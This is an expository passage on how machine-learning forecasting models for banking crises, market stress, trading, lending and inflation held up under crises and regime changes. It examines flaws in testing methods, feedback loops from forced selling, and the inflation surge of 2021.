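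The main test, however, ignored time order. Bluwstein and colleagues divided the country-years at random into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth, then rotated until each group had served as the test set. They repeated this five-fold cross-validation at least 100 times with new random divisions. A model could be tested on France in 2007 after training on Spain and the Netherlands in 2007 and on France in 2013. Bluwstein and colleagues acknowledge that this means predicting past crises with data from the future.

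### How much of the gap comes from the test

Random cross-validation probably favours flexible models most. Two of the twelve inputs that Bluwstein and colleagues used were worldwide averages of credit growth and the yield curve, calculated from all countries except the one in question. These averages are nearly the same for every country in a given year, so they can nearly identify the year. A tree trained on four-fifths of the countries in 2007 can use them to isolate that year and assign a high crisis probability to the remaining countries. A logistic regression can't single out a year because it has one fixed weight for each input. Bluwstein and colleagues kept the two pre-crisis years of a single crisis in the same group, but in their main test, countries in the same global crisis could still be split between the training and test sets. Nobody has measured how much identifying the year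 from these averages adds to the scores.

The threshold also matters. Bluwstein and colleagues set theirs so that each model caught exactly 80% of the pre-crisis years in the test, which a forecaster can't do in advance. On the scale that Beutel and colleagues used, the extremely randomised trees score 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62 and logistic regression scores 0.49. So the best machine-learning model in the easier test did about as well as Beutel and colleagues' plain regression did in the stricter one (0.605), though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

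Beutel and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work. Alessi and Detken had argued for random forests based on cross-validation, which gave an AUC of 0.94 for the forest and 0.84 and 0.93 for two regressions. All three figures look too high for crisis prediction, and even if they are accepted, the better regression was only 0.01 below the forest.

But cross-validation cannot explain the whole disagreement. Bluwstein and colleagues also tested forecasts in time order and report that their main results generally held. They preferred cross-validation for the main comparison because forecasting tests contain so few crises that differences between models are hard to distinguish from chance. Holopainen and Sarlin also tested in time order, and most of their machine-learning methods beat logistic regression. Beutel and colleagues reasonably suspect that this was because more than 95% of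 the pre-crisis periods in that study fell in the test period, leaving the earliest models almost none to learn from.

The data probably explain much of the remaining difference. Bluwstein and colleagues had more than twice as many crises, and flexible methods need more examples. They also used the slope of the yield curve, which Beutel and colleagues did not. Their winning method was not among the four that Beutel and colleagues tested. Random cross-validation probably inflates the scores of flexible models and widens their lead, but there is no good reason to think it creates the lead on the longer dataset. A clearer answer would require running both groups' methods on the same data under both tests.

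Fouliard, Howell, Rey and Stavrakeva combine several models, including regressions and decision trees, to forecast crises in seven countries between 1985 and 2018, according to Bluwstein and colleagues. As outcomes arrive, the weights shift toward the models that have recently done well. One common rule of this kind multiplies each model's weight by e^(−ηL), where L is the model's latest error and η sets the speed of adjustment. If two equally weighted models put the chance of a crisis at 40% and 10%, and a crisis follows, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.81. With η at 2, the first model's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 71%.

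Weighting the models by their past performance respects time order, and it improves on a fixed model if the best method changes slowly. However, outcomes are known only after a delay. With a warning window of up to three years, the weights in 2007 could reflect only how the models had done on cases from about 2004 and earlier, and the next large correction to the weights would come after the crisis had begun. Bluwstein and colleagues list this study among those that favour machine learning over regression, but the combination includes regressions, so the study does not cleanly compare the two.

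### Forecasting stress in particular markets

Some recent work predicts strain in particular markets instead of full crises. Strain can be measured every day, so researchers don't have to wait decades for another example, although neighbouring days in one episode are far from independent. In a January 2026 article for the Systemic Risk Centre, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, described two such studies. Each economist had worked on one of them.

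One study uses random forests to forecast conditions in the American markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. It forecasts a range of outcomes, including the level of stress that conditions should exceed only 10% of the time. Forecasts of that level are scored by quantile loss, which adds 0.9 for each unit a forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high, so it mainly penalizes underestimating stress. For foreign exchange three months ahead, the forest's loss was at best 27% lower than that of simple models that extrapolate from past values. A lower average loss does not show how many separate episodes of stress the model would have caught.

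The other study concerns trades between euros and yen. Changing euros into yen directly should give the same amount as going through a third currency such as the dollar, and traders normally remove any difference within seconds. When differences persist, something is obstructing the market. The researchers trained a neural network on more than 100 daily series up to the end of 2020 to forecast the size of these differences 60 working days ahead. In tests on 2021 to 2024, its forecasts indicated higher risk before the American bank failures of March 2023 and showed some signs of it before the British pension funds' bond sales of September 2022. The 2023 warning is more impressive because none of the network's inputs came directly from the banking sector.

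Two successes are very little evidence, however. The network also failed to predict the market disruption at the start of Covid, which the article attributes to a cause wholly outside the financial system. The training data ran past that episode, so the network should already have seen it.

The researchers then gave the most important inputs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, and had it search financial news from July 2023 for possible triggers of the bond-market turmoil that October. It found articles about disagreements over American interest rates and about crowded bets on currencies. Because Google released the model in 2025, its training data may have included information about October 2023, a problem known as look-ahead leakage. The search could still save an analyst time, but the demonstration does not show that the model could have identified the cause in advance.

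### Detectors that changed with the crisis

Two small, unreplicated preprints illustrate how poorly a detector developed on one crisis can perform on another. In *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress*, Mazumder and Mazumder (2026) analysed the shape of share-price movements by turning daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into points in a four-dimensional space, linking nearby points and counting the loops. The paper is mostly about quantum computing, but these results came from ordinary computation. The warning score was the number of loops in a two-year window, and a window counted as positive if it was associated with a fall of more than 10% within 90 days.

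The AUC was 0.818 on windows starting in 2007 to 2010, 0.515 on the falling market of 2022, and 0.009 on the Covid crash. Guessing would score about 0.5. The Covid score was far lower because the calm windows had more loops than the crash windows in almost every pair. A different threshold would not have helped, since the AUC doesn't depend on one. Reversing the score would have separated the Covid crash windows from the calm ones almost perfectly, but nobody could have known to do that beforehand. Mazumder and Mazumder suggest that loops may follow the slow build-up of stress seen before 2008 rather than a sudden shock from outside, or that the distance at which they linked points may have suited only the price swings of the earlier period.

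Even the 0.818 is unreliable. Only 10 of the 64 test windows were positive, and each window shared 492 of its 500 trading days with the next. The detector flagged all 10 positive windows, but also about 26 of the 54 calm ones. The training-test split used each window's start date, so training windows that began in late 2006 ran well into 2008 and contained much of the same crisis as the first test windows. The drop from 0.818 to 0.009 therefore partly reflects the change from testing on a familiar crisis to testing on a new one.

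In *Geometric Observables for Financial Regime Detection*, Hammond (2026) compared three detectors on nine episodes between 2010 and 2023, using only earlier crises to tune them. All three measured changes in the geometry of returns on two US stock funds. Hammond scored them by Cohen's d, the difference between a detector's average reading in a crisis and outside one, in standard deviations. The Berry Phase Rate scored highest in five episodes and Multi-Lag Fidelity in the other four. On the bank failures of 2023, the Berry Phase Rate scored 1.54 and Multi-Lag Fidelity 0.22. On the euro crisis of 2011, they scored 0.08 and 1.43 respectively.

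Hammond tested in a wider comparison whether particular detectors suit particular kinds of crisis and found no significant pattern. The scores are noisy, so the best detector would change from one episode to the next by chance alone. The Berry Phase Rate's performance also depended on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers. In one version of the test, its median score was 0.71 with the original set and between 0.36 and 0.49 with four others. The detectors mostly reacted to stress that had already begun. In a separate test in the same paper, a random forest detected all seven crises, typically five days after they began, with 3.6 false alarms a year. The Berry Phase Rate detected five, after about 24 days, with 1.2 false alarms a year. Which is preferable depends on how harmful a false alarm is, but neither gives early warning in the sense used for the banking-crisis models.

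### What happens once regulators rely on a model

Antonio Coppola of Stanford and Christopher Clayton of Yale built a model to help supervisors predict who will have to sell in a crisis, and what they will sell. The model is a graph transformer, a neural network that learns from a web of connections, in this case between investors and the assets they hold. Gilson (2026) reports in *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis*, written for Stanford's business school, that the model was trained on 14 years of holdings ending in 2019 and then accurately predicted how investors traded in the crash of 2020.

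This result is encouraging because the crash came from a cause absent from the training data. The model may have succeeded because investors under pressure sell according to what they own and owe, whatever started the panic. But it did not forecast the crash itself, and 2020 is a single test. Coppola says the approach needs much more research before central banks could use it.

He and Clayton also warn that investors will respond if regulators rely on such a model. Some may buy the assets that it marks as vulnerable, expecting the authorities to step in when prices fall. For example, an asset might earn a fund an extra 1% in 19 years out of 20 and lose 30% in the other. The fund would lose about 0.55% a year on average, so it does not buy the asset. If it expects a rescue to limit the loss to 10%, it would gain about 0.45% a year on average, so it buys. Marking the asset as vulnerable has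 then led the fund to hold more of it. Other investors may do the opposite and move their risks to parts of the financial system that the regulator cannot see and the model has no data on. Both responses are examples of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people act on it.

None of the tests above could have detected this, because no regulator was acting on the forecasts in the years the data cover. Acting on the forecasts would also make the models harder to score, because a correct warning that led an authority to prevent a crisis would count as a false alarm. Coppola and Clayton propose using the predictive model to find where the system is vulnerable, and economic theory about cause and effect to judge what an intervention would do.

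## Trading and lending models when market behaviour changes

Investors can make a model wrong even when no regulator is acting on it, because their trades set the prices that the model predicts. If many funds sell because they expect a fall, they cause one. This is called endogenous risk, and data from calm years contain very little of it. Several famous crashes in which computers sold heavily are examples, but in most of them the computers were following rules that people had written, so these crashes are weaker evidence about learned systems than they may seem.

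### How a forced sale feeds on itself

Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100. It bought them with 10 of its own money, which is its equity, and 90 of borrowed money. Its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 10, the most its lender allows. If prices then fall by 1%, the shares are worth 99 and the debt is still 90, so equity falls to 9 and leverage rises to 11. With equity of 9, the fund may hold shares worth at most 90, so it has to sell shares worth 9 and use the money to repay debt.

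Buyers want a lower price before they take those shares. Say each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05 points, starting from 100. Selling 9 units lowers it by another 0.45, which cuts the fund's equity again and forces another sale. If the fund sells 9 units for every point the price falls, the total fall is

1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8%.

If there is a second, identical fund, each sells 9 units after the first fall, which causes a further fall of 0.9 percentage points. The total fall is then 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10%, enough to wipe out both funds' equity. With n such funds, the formula is 1 / (1 − 0.45n). It doesn't work for three funds because each round of selling is then bigger than the last.

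These first-order results ignore that the funds have less to sell after each round. Allowing for that barely changes the result for one fund. With two funds, the price falls by a little over 4% and each fund loses more than a third of its equity. With three, the price falls by roughly 10%. The simple formula therefore overstates the damage, but the damage still grows much faster than the number of funds.

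The initial 1% shock came from outside the market, and the market's own reaction produced the rest. Even a fund that knows its own accounts perfectly can't work out the total effect, because that depends on how many others bought the same shares with borrowed money. A risk model trained on years in which nobody had to sell would have learned that a 1% shock stays at about 1%.

This arithmetic is the same whether the seller is a neural network, a hand-written rule or a frightened person, but the type of seller might affect how fast a crisis unfolds. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, since whoever sells first gets the best price. Their prediction is theoretical. They acknowledge that AI interacting with the financial system's weaknesses has not yet caused a notable crisis, and they rely instead on episodes involving older trading algorithms.

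### Profit on most days, survival on one

Danielsson and Uthemann call the switch from seeking profit to seeking survival the "one day out of a thousand" problem. They explain it with a criterion that A. D. Roy proposed in 1952, which they summarise as maximising profits subject to not going bankrupt. On the one day when bankruptcy threatens, the firm hoards cash, calls in loans and sells what it can. Its goal hasn't changed, but a model trained on the other 999 days has no examples of how the firm acts when its survival is at risk.

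On that day, they argue, an AI system has two basic choices, to run or to stay. Suppose a fund that stays gains 1 if there is no crisis and loses 10 if there is, while a fund that runs loses 2 without a crisis and 3 with one. Running is better when the chance of a crisis is above 30%. Below that, the fund does better by holding its shares, or even buying more while they are cheap, which steadies the market. A small rise in the chance of a crisis, from 29% to 31%, can therefore switch the same system from steadying the market to helping to break it.

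The chance of a crisis depends on what every fund does, because each fund that runs pushes prices down and makes a crisis more likely for the rest. Economists call this a strategic complementarity, meaning that one player's action makes the same action more attractive to others. The same facts can therefore lead to either calm or a run, since each fund is right to do what it expects all the others to do. More data on companies' profits or borrowers' incomes would not settle which will happen.

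The fund would need to know how other firms will react, and Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this information exists. Firms don't announce how they would behave under extreme stress, and probably don't know themselves, since the circumstances and even the staff will be different.

According to the Lucas critique, reactions also depend on the rules in force. For example, an authority might have accurate records showing that funds sell 2 units for each point that prices fall. If it lowers the maximum leverage from 15 to 10 to make the funds safer, funds that used to have room to spare could now be at the limit and sell 9 units per point, rather than the 2 recorded under the old limit.

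Goodhart's law applies more narrowly, to measures that an authority uses as targets. Banks that must meet a capital ratio look for ways to report a higher one. Danielsson and Uthemann's recent example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. It valued government bonds at their historical cost, so its accounts did not fully reflect how far the bonds' prices fell when interest rates rose. A model trained on reported capital would have relied on these overstated values.

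Danielsson and Uthemann, following the economist Christopher Sims, argue that a model of this kind can still be reliable if its training data include the relevant policy changes. Central banks change interest rates often enough to leave a record of how markets respond, but there is no comparable record for the first rescue of a new type of fund.

### Selling by rule in 1987 and 2025

On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth, their largest one-day fall ever. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by selling as prices fall. In one simple version, a fund worth 100 that must not drop below 80 holds shares worth three times the difference, or 60. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth 94 and the difference is 14, so it may hold only 42 in shares. Its shares are now worth 54, so it sells 12. The rule works for one fund in a deep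 market, but in October 1987 many funds had to sell at once and could not get the prices they had counted on.

Portfolio insurance used selling rules derived from option pricing theory, not learned from data. In October 1987, these rules probably made an existing fall in share prices much worse. Danielsson and Uthemann, citing work by Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, go too far in attributing the crash to algorithmic trading, because share prices also collapsed that month in many countries where portfolio insurance was rare.

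The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 followed the same pattern with far more leverage. After President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, prices dropped and exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. A trader who puts up $10 to hold $100 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange sells the position shortly before that point. The sale pushes the price closer to the level at which the exchange must sell the next trader's position. Some exchanges also closed profitable positions because the traders on the losing side could no longer pay.

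The selling also distorted the prices that the rules relied on. On Binance, the largest exchange, USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, traded as low as about 65 cents, while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own prices, so traders who had pledged USDe appeared to have too little. These liquidation rules were written by hand as well, and nothing suggests that a learned model set off the cascade, but a learned system using the same price would have received the same bad input.

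### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer had the worst losses in their history, although the stock market as a whole was calm for the first few days. Most of these funds were market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and sold short an equal amount of others (selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls), so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out.

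The funds kept their methods secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed the week with a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With N shares, the weight of share i is

w_i = −(1/N) · (R_i − R_m),

where R_i is the share's return on the previous day and R_m is the average return of all the shares. A share that lagged the average by two points gets twice the purchase of one that lagged by one. The strategy profits when yesterday's moves partly reverse. Without borrowing beyond the standard limit, its returns that week were:

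| Day | Test strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 returns. It lost only 0.43% over the whole week, so an investor who looked only at weekly figures would have missed the drop.

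Leverage magnified these losses at real funds. The strategy's average daily profit had shrunk from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money went into the same trades. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund with leverage of 2 to 1 in 1998 would have needed about 9 to 1 in 2007 to earn the same return. At 8 to 1, the returns in the table are four times as large, and the three-day loss is about 27%. Newspapers reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds.

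Friday's rebound helped only funds that still held their positions. A fund leveraged 8 to 1 that kept all its positions would have been down about 4% between Tuesday morning and Friday evening. If it had halved them on Thursday night, it would have been down about 16%. But funds could not always keep their positions, because a 27% loss raises leverage from 8 to 1 to 11 to 1, and lenders may refuse to allow that.

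Goldman Sachs's finance chief said at the time that the firm had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. The estimate of the standard deviation was wrong because it came from a period when funds were not all selling the same shares.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its shares quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. That moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then cut their own positions. The Friday rebound supports this, because prices would probably have stayed where they were if the funds had simply been wrong about the companies. Khandani and Lo call their account tentative and had no access to any fund's trades. Their later study, *What Happened To The Quants In August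 2007?* (2011), used transactions data in further simulations. It suggests that there was a brief burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, and that from 8 August the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew.

Danielsson and Uthemann, citing Khandani and Lo, list this episode as another case of stress due to algorithmic trading and date it to June. But Khandani and Lo blame the sudden liquidation more than any failure of the algorithms. Their test strategy is a fixed formula that does not learn from data. Some of the real funds may well have used models fitted to data, but there is no evidence that a learned model started the selling.

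The same strategy showed no clear effect in August 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse. A manager who tested it on that crisis in 2006 would have concluded that it was safe. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer funds were running such strategies in 1998, with less money and less leverage. The strategy and its test would have used only past share prices, which don't show these differences.

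### March 2020

The Covid crash provides a rare case of a fund manager blaming its own models, which were trained on past data. Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful quantitative firms, told investors in 2020 that its funds had too little protection during the March collapse and too much during the rebound from April to June, because its models had overcompensated for the earlier trouble. It added that funds relying on models trained on historical data could be expected to behave abnormally in such an abnormal year. Its main fund for outside investors lost roughly a fifth of its value in 2020.

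This is better evidence than anything from 1987 or 2007, though it is still a manager's account of its own losses. It also shows that adapting to a crisis can hurt returns, because a model that updates on a crash takes less risk just when the authorities step in and prices recover. Medallion, the firm's fund for its own staff, gained about 76% in 2020. It trades much more quickly, so it may have relied on patterns that last for hours or days and depended less on 2020 resembling earlier years.

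Nor did a model need to have seen a pandemic to avoid the worst. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to move, rose from about 17 on 21 February 2020 to about 40 a week later. A fund that sets its holdings by the common rule

holdings = capital × (target volatility / current volatility)

would have cut them by more than half over that week if it took the VIX as its measure. Share prices still had about a quarter of their value to lose before they reached their low on 23 March. A machine-learning fund that reduced its risk in February could have done so by learning this one relation, that rough days tend to follow rough days, which has held in crises with very different causes.

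However, the success of such a fund is weaker evidence about the market as a whole. If many funds apply the same relation, they all sell as volatility rises. Their selling raises volatility further, which starts the loop from the forced-sale example even though no lender has demanded anything.

### Fund losses in 2026

Many funds lost money again in March 2026, when war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Oil rose above $100 a barrel for the first time since 2022, and expectations about inflation and interest rates changed abruptly. According to The Business Times' *Hedge funds walloped by a month of turmoil sparked by war*, traders had to exit crowded positions, and the losers included Citadel, Millennium and other multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among separate trading teams. *Iran Conflict Triggers Worst Drawdowns Since 2022*, from a trade website,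 reports losses of 4.3% at Balyasny and 4.5% at ExodusPoint.

Computer-driven funds that follow trends also lost money. Part-way through the month, they were down nearly 4% on one index and just over 2% on another, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan says hedge funds hit by worst drawdown since April*. These funds buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, so a sudden reversal hurts them whether a person chose the rule or a program fitted it to data. Neither article links any loss to a learned model.

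Funds run by people did not consistently beat those run by models. The biggest gain that The Business Times reports, 30.6%, was at a commodities fund run on human judgement, but the Alpha fund of Kepos Capital, a quantitative firm, also made money. In Asia, the systematic fund Quantedge Global lost 8.2% in March, according to Asia Today's *아시아 헤지펀드, 美·이란 전쟁으로 큰 손실 기록*. This loss was close to the median of 6.9% for the region's macro funds, which bet on interest rates, currencies and other broad trends, and smaller than the 10.2% loss at one of them. By 16 April, after the ceasefire, Quantedge was reporting a gain of 9.7%.

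The losses of October and November 2026 look more like August 2007. In October, an index of market-neutral share funds fell by 2.48%, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. As in 2007, funds designed to be independent of the market lost more than the market did. Much of the loss came from falling AI share prices, so news coverage often mentioned AI, but mainly as something the funds had invested in.

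Fixed loss limits forced some of the sales. Many multi-strategy funds make a team start selling once it has lost 5% and may close it down at 7.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds*. Such a limit protects the fund from one bad team, but it helps less when many teams own the same shares and reach 5% in the same week. CNA's *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026) reports a research firm's warning that overlap among the ten largest multi-strategy funds was high and growing, which means that n in the forced-sale formula was rising.

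On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology and other companies, fell by 6.4%, its biggest drop since March 2020, according to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026). The Hindustan Times article argues against forced selling by hedge funds as the explanation, because managers had already sold so much that they had little left, and they had sold more on six days in the previous month than they did that day. Other automatic sellers were still active. Volatility-control funds, which use rules like the one above, had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, published on 25 November. Goldman Sachs expected trend-following funds to sell another $68 billion over the next five trading days.

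These strategies react to data, but their basic rules are simple enough for a person to write down. Hedgeweek does not mention learned models. The closest candidate is Engineers Gate, a quantitative fund that parted with most of a team combining systematic investing with analysis of individual companies. Cash.ch reports that the fund's founder told clients the team's results over 18 months had not been good enough, but it does not report whether a trained model was at fault.

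The record of real trading losses shows a great deal of endogenous risk but very little that can be traced to a learned system, partly because funds do not publish their methods. A learned model could have contributed to any of the hedge-fund losses without outsiders finding out, so the lack of evidence is not proof that the models performed well.

### Loans, payment holidays and state support

Evidence on lending is more direct, because regulators can ask banks about their models. In the Bank of England's August 2020 survey, about 35% of banks reported worse machine-learning performance. That is about nine of the 26 banks in the published results, which exclude six responses from insurers. The 26 banks hold around 88% of UK bank assets, but the 35% figure gives each bank equal weight, so the nine could be large or small lenders.

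Any model fitted to earlier years had this problem, whether it used machine learning or was a simple regression with a few weights. The Bank of England notes that banks had to recalibrate traditional models too, because unemployment was rising and many mortgage borrowers had paused their payments.

Payment holidays also made the usual remedy, retraining the model on recent data, unreliable. For example, 60 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers might default in a normal year. In a recession, the number who can't pay doubles to 120, but 90 of them get a payment holiday and the bank's records list them as up to date, so only 30 defaults appear. A model retrained on those records learns that a deep recession cuts the default rate from 6% to 3%, and it will approve too many loans once the holidays end. The old model might have predicted 12%, which would look far too pessimistic against the same records.

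The old model might really have been too pessimistic, because some of the 90 will find work and resume paying. State support prevented some defaults and postponed others, and the records from 2020 do not distinguish between them. The national figures are ambiguous in the same way. Company insolvencies in England and Wales fell by about a quarter in 2020, even though the UK economy shrank by about a tenth. A default model that had correctly learned from earlier recessions would have predicted a rise.

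Government guarantees changed banks' lending decisions as well as their data. Under the UK's Bounce Back Loan scheme, the government covered 100% of a lender's losses, and borrowers did not have to pass a credit check. The bank in the earlier £10,000 loan example should normally refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 9.1%. If the state covers the whole loss, the bank can profitably lend to almost anyone, so even a perfect forecast of default would not change its decision. The scheme also left banks with many borrowers they had never assessed. According to the Bank of England, banks later used machine learning to identify the riskier loans in some portfolios.

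Half of the banks surveyed said that Covid had made machine learning and data science more important to their future operations, and none said it had made them less important. They used these tools to answer a surge of customer enquiries and to process applications for guaranteed loans. Both tasks involve many similar cases, and a single mistake does limited damage, so the survey result does not contradict the problems with credit models.

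Market stress may also make lending models more vulnerable to manipulated inputs. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Baviskar (2025) made small changes to loan data, chosen to increase the models' errors the most. The AUC fell by 0.088 for a model of loans from turbulent months and by 0.045 for one of loans from calm months, a ratio of 1.97. The evidence is weak because the loans date from 2014 and 2015, and "stress" meant only a VIX above 20. Both models also had a perfect AUC of 1 before the manipulation, which no genuine forecast of default achieves, so some of the inputs probably revealed the outcome.

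Lenders, like traders, can create endogenous risk. The Bank of England found that smaller banks were relying more on outside suppliers for data and ready-made models, and warned that widespread use of one supplier's model could lead to herding. Suppose ten banks use a model that raises its default forecast for restaurants. All ten stop renewing restaurants' loans in the same month, and some restaurants close that could have survived with credit from any one of the banks. The forecast then looks accurate, and the next version of the model is trained on those failures without accounting for the banks' role in causing them.

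## Inflation forecasting models in the surge of 2021–2022 and since

Inflation models are easier to judge than trading or lending models, because statistical offices publish inflation figures every month and economists usually publish their methods. The surge was also a hard test of these models, since US inflation had been low for most of the three decades before 2021 and then reached about 9% in 2022.

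Even in calm years, simple inflation forecasts are hard to beat. The best known is the random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay at its current rate. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that between 1984 and 2000 it had done at least as well as several versions of the Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment or another measure of spare capacity in the economy.

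Machine learning seemed to change this. In 2021, Marcelo Medeiros and three co-authors compared many methods on US data and found random forests the most accurate. Beck and Wolf (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, call the random forest the clear winner of that comparison. It was a proper out-of-sample test, but it started in 1990 and ended before the pandemic, so it contained no surge in inflation.

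Naghi and colleagues extended the comparison to 2022 and to other countries. *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025) reports that the forest's advantage also appeared in UK data but was less convincing in Canadian data. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) reports that the forest's forecasts on US data were poor in 2020–2022.

### Why adding the 1970s changes little

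A random forest can't forecast inflation above the highest rate in its training data, so one trained only on years with 1% to 4% inflation can't forecast 7%. Adding data from the 1970s, when US inflation went above 10%, raises that limit, but the forecast still depends on how much weight the model gives those years.

Suppose the forest gives 95% of the weight to calm periods that averaged 2% and 5% to periods in the 1970s that averaged 10%. Its forecast is

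0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%.

The model would have to give the 1970s about 63% of the weight to forecast 7%. That was unlikely at the end of 2020, because recent inflation is usually one of the most useful inputs for grouping cases. US prices had risen by only 1.4% over the previous year, whereas the yearly rate never went below 3% between 1973 and 1980. A tree that split its data on recent inflation would therefore have grouped December 2020 with the calm periods.

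### Forecasts frozen at the end of 2020

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, calculated what a range of methods would have forecast for each month of 2021 using only data available up to December 2020. He measured inflation as the monthly rise in the consumer price index (CPI), converted to a yearly rate. By this measure, inflation averaged 6.93% in 2021, ranging from 2.94% in January to 11.51% in October.

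His benchmark was an ARMA model, which predicts inflation from the previous month's inflation and the previous month's forecast error. The error drops out after the first month, because nobody knows future errors, and each later forecast follows from the one before:

next forecast = α + ρ × previous forecast

The model, fitted to data from 1960 to 2020, had α = 0.49 and ρ = 0.86. Repeating this step from any starting point moves the forecast towards α/(1 − ρ), which is 3.5%. The forecasts for 2021 therefore rose only from 3.43% in January to 3.58% in December.

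Stevanović also tested five machine-learning methods: a random forest, a neural network and three regressions that shrink the weights on less useful inputs. All five used about 128 monthly series on the US economy. Their average forecast for the year was 3.00%, lower than the ARMA model's, and their average for December was 2.07%, when inflation was 8.26%. His tables give only the average of the five, so the random forest can't be compared with the others.

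Models designed to adapt did no better. One switched between a low-inflation and a high-inflation state, but as of December 2020 it gave the high state almost no probability and forecast 3.29%. Another, which let its coefficients change from January 2020, adapted to the falling prices of the first lockdowns and forecast 1.73%, the worst result of all.

The surveys and official forecasts were also too low. The figures below are averages of forecasts that forecasters updated during 2021, so most of them drew on data that the frozen models did not have:

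| Source | Average forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed's daily estimate | 4.49% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 3.89% |
| Federal Reserve's policy committee (FOMC) | 3.83% |
| Blue Chip survey of forecasters | 3.37% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2.65% |

The FOMC forecasts a different index, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which rose by 5.96% on Stevanović's measure, not 6.93%.

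A further problem with the Blue Chip comparison is that the forecasters were probably predicting the rise in the average price level from 2020 to 2021, which was 4.7%. In December 2021, when they had seen nearly all of the year's price data, their average forecast was 4.6%, and the averages of the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts were only 0.2 points apart. If they were predicting that rise, the December forecast was almost exactly right, but January's 2.0% was still far too low. The table is good evidence that almost everyone missed the surge, but it doesn't reliably rank the forecasts by size of error.

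### Borrowing from the 1970s

Stevanović then adjusted the ARMA model in three ways, each of which gave the 1970s more influence.

The intercept correction adds old forecast errors to the new forecasts. The old errors come from fitting the model to data up to January 1978, forecasting the next 12 months, and comparing each forecast with the outcome. Inflation was rising at the time, so most of these forecasts were too low. The correction adds the first month's error to the forecast for January 2021, the second month's to February, and so on. For March, the ordinary forecast of 3.47% plus the old error of 5.08 points gives a corrected forecast of 8.55%. The corrected forecasts averaged 6.83% for the year, 0.10 points below the outcome.

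The second adjustment, which he calls the similarity approach, refits the model on only the 96 months from 1973 to 1980. This gives α = 0.83 and ρ = 0.90, so the forecasts move towards 8.3% instead of 3.5%, and they averaged 6.19%.

Kernel weighting uses every month since 1960 but gives more weight to those that resembled December 2020. The weight on month t is proportional to

exp(−½ × ((z_t − z_T)/b)²),

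where z_t is the growth rate of the oil price in that month, z_T is its growth rate in December 2020, and b sets how quickly the weight falls as the two differ. With the b he used, about 23, a month whose oil growth differed by 23 points gets 61% of the maximum weight, and one that differed by 70 points gets about 1%. The result was a forecast of 7.82%, based on the equivalent of about 33 months of data.

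The intercept correction's yearly average makes it look more accurate than it was. It forecast 4.65% for October, when inflation was 11.51%, and 8.28% for August, when inflation was 3.41%, and such errors largely cancelled out. The last column below, calculated from the monthly forecasts that Stevanović reports, shows the average size of the miss in a single month:

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Average monthly miss, in points |
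|---|---|---|
| ARMA, 1960–2020 | 3.52% | 3.5 |
| Five machine-learning methods | 3.00% | 4.2 |
| Intercept correction | 6.83% | 2.8 |
| ARMA, 1973–1980 | 6.19% | 2.1 |
| Kernel weighting | 7.82% | 1.9 |

All three adjustments still beat the benchmark, but by a much smaller margin than in the yearly averages, and the intercept correction drops from first place to third.

Stevanović concludes that the main cause of the failure was the mix of years in the data, not the form of the models. The similarity approach's results support this, since it changes the years and keeps the formula. It also did well on other price indices. For core CPI, which excludes food and energy, it forecast 5.31%, and the actual figure was 5.34%.

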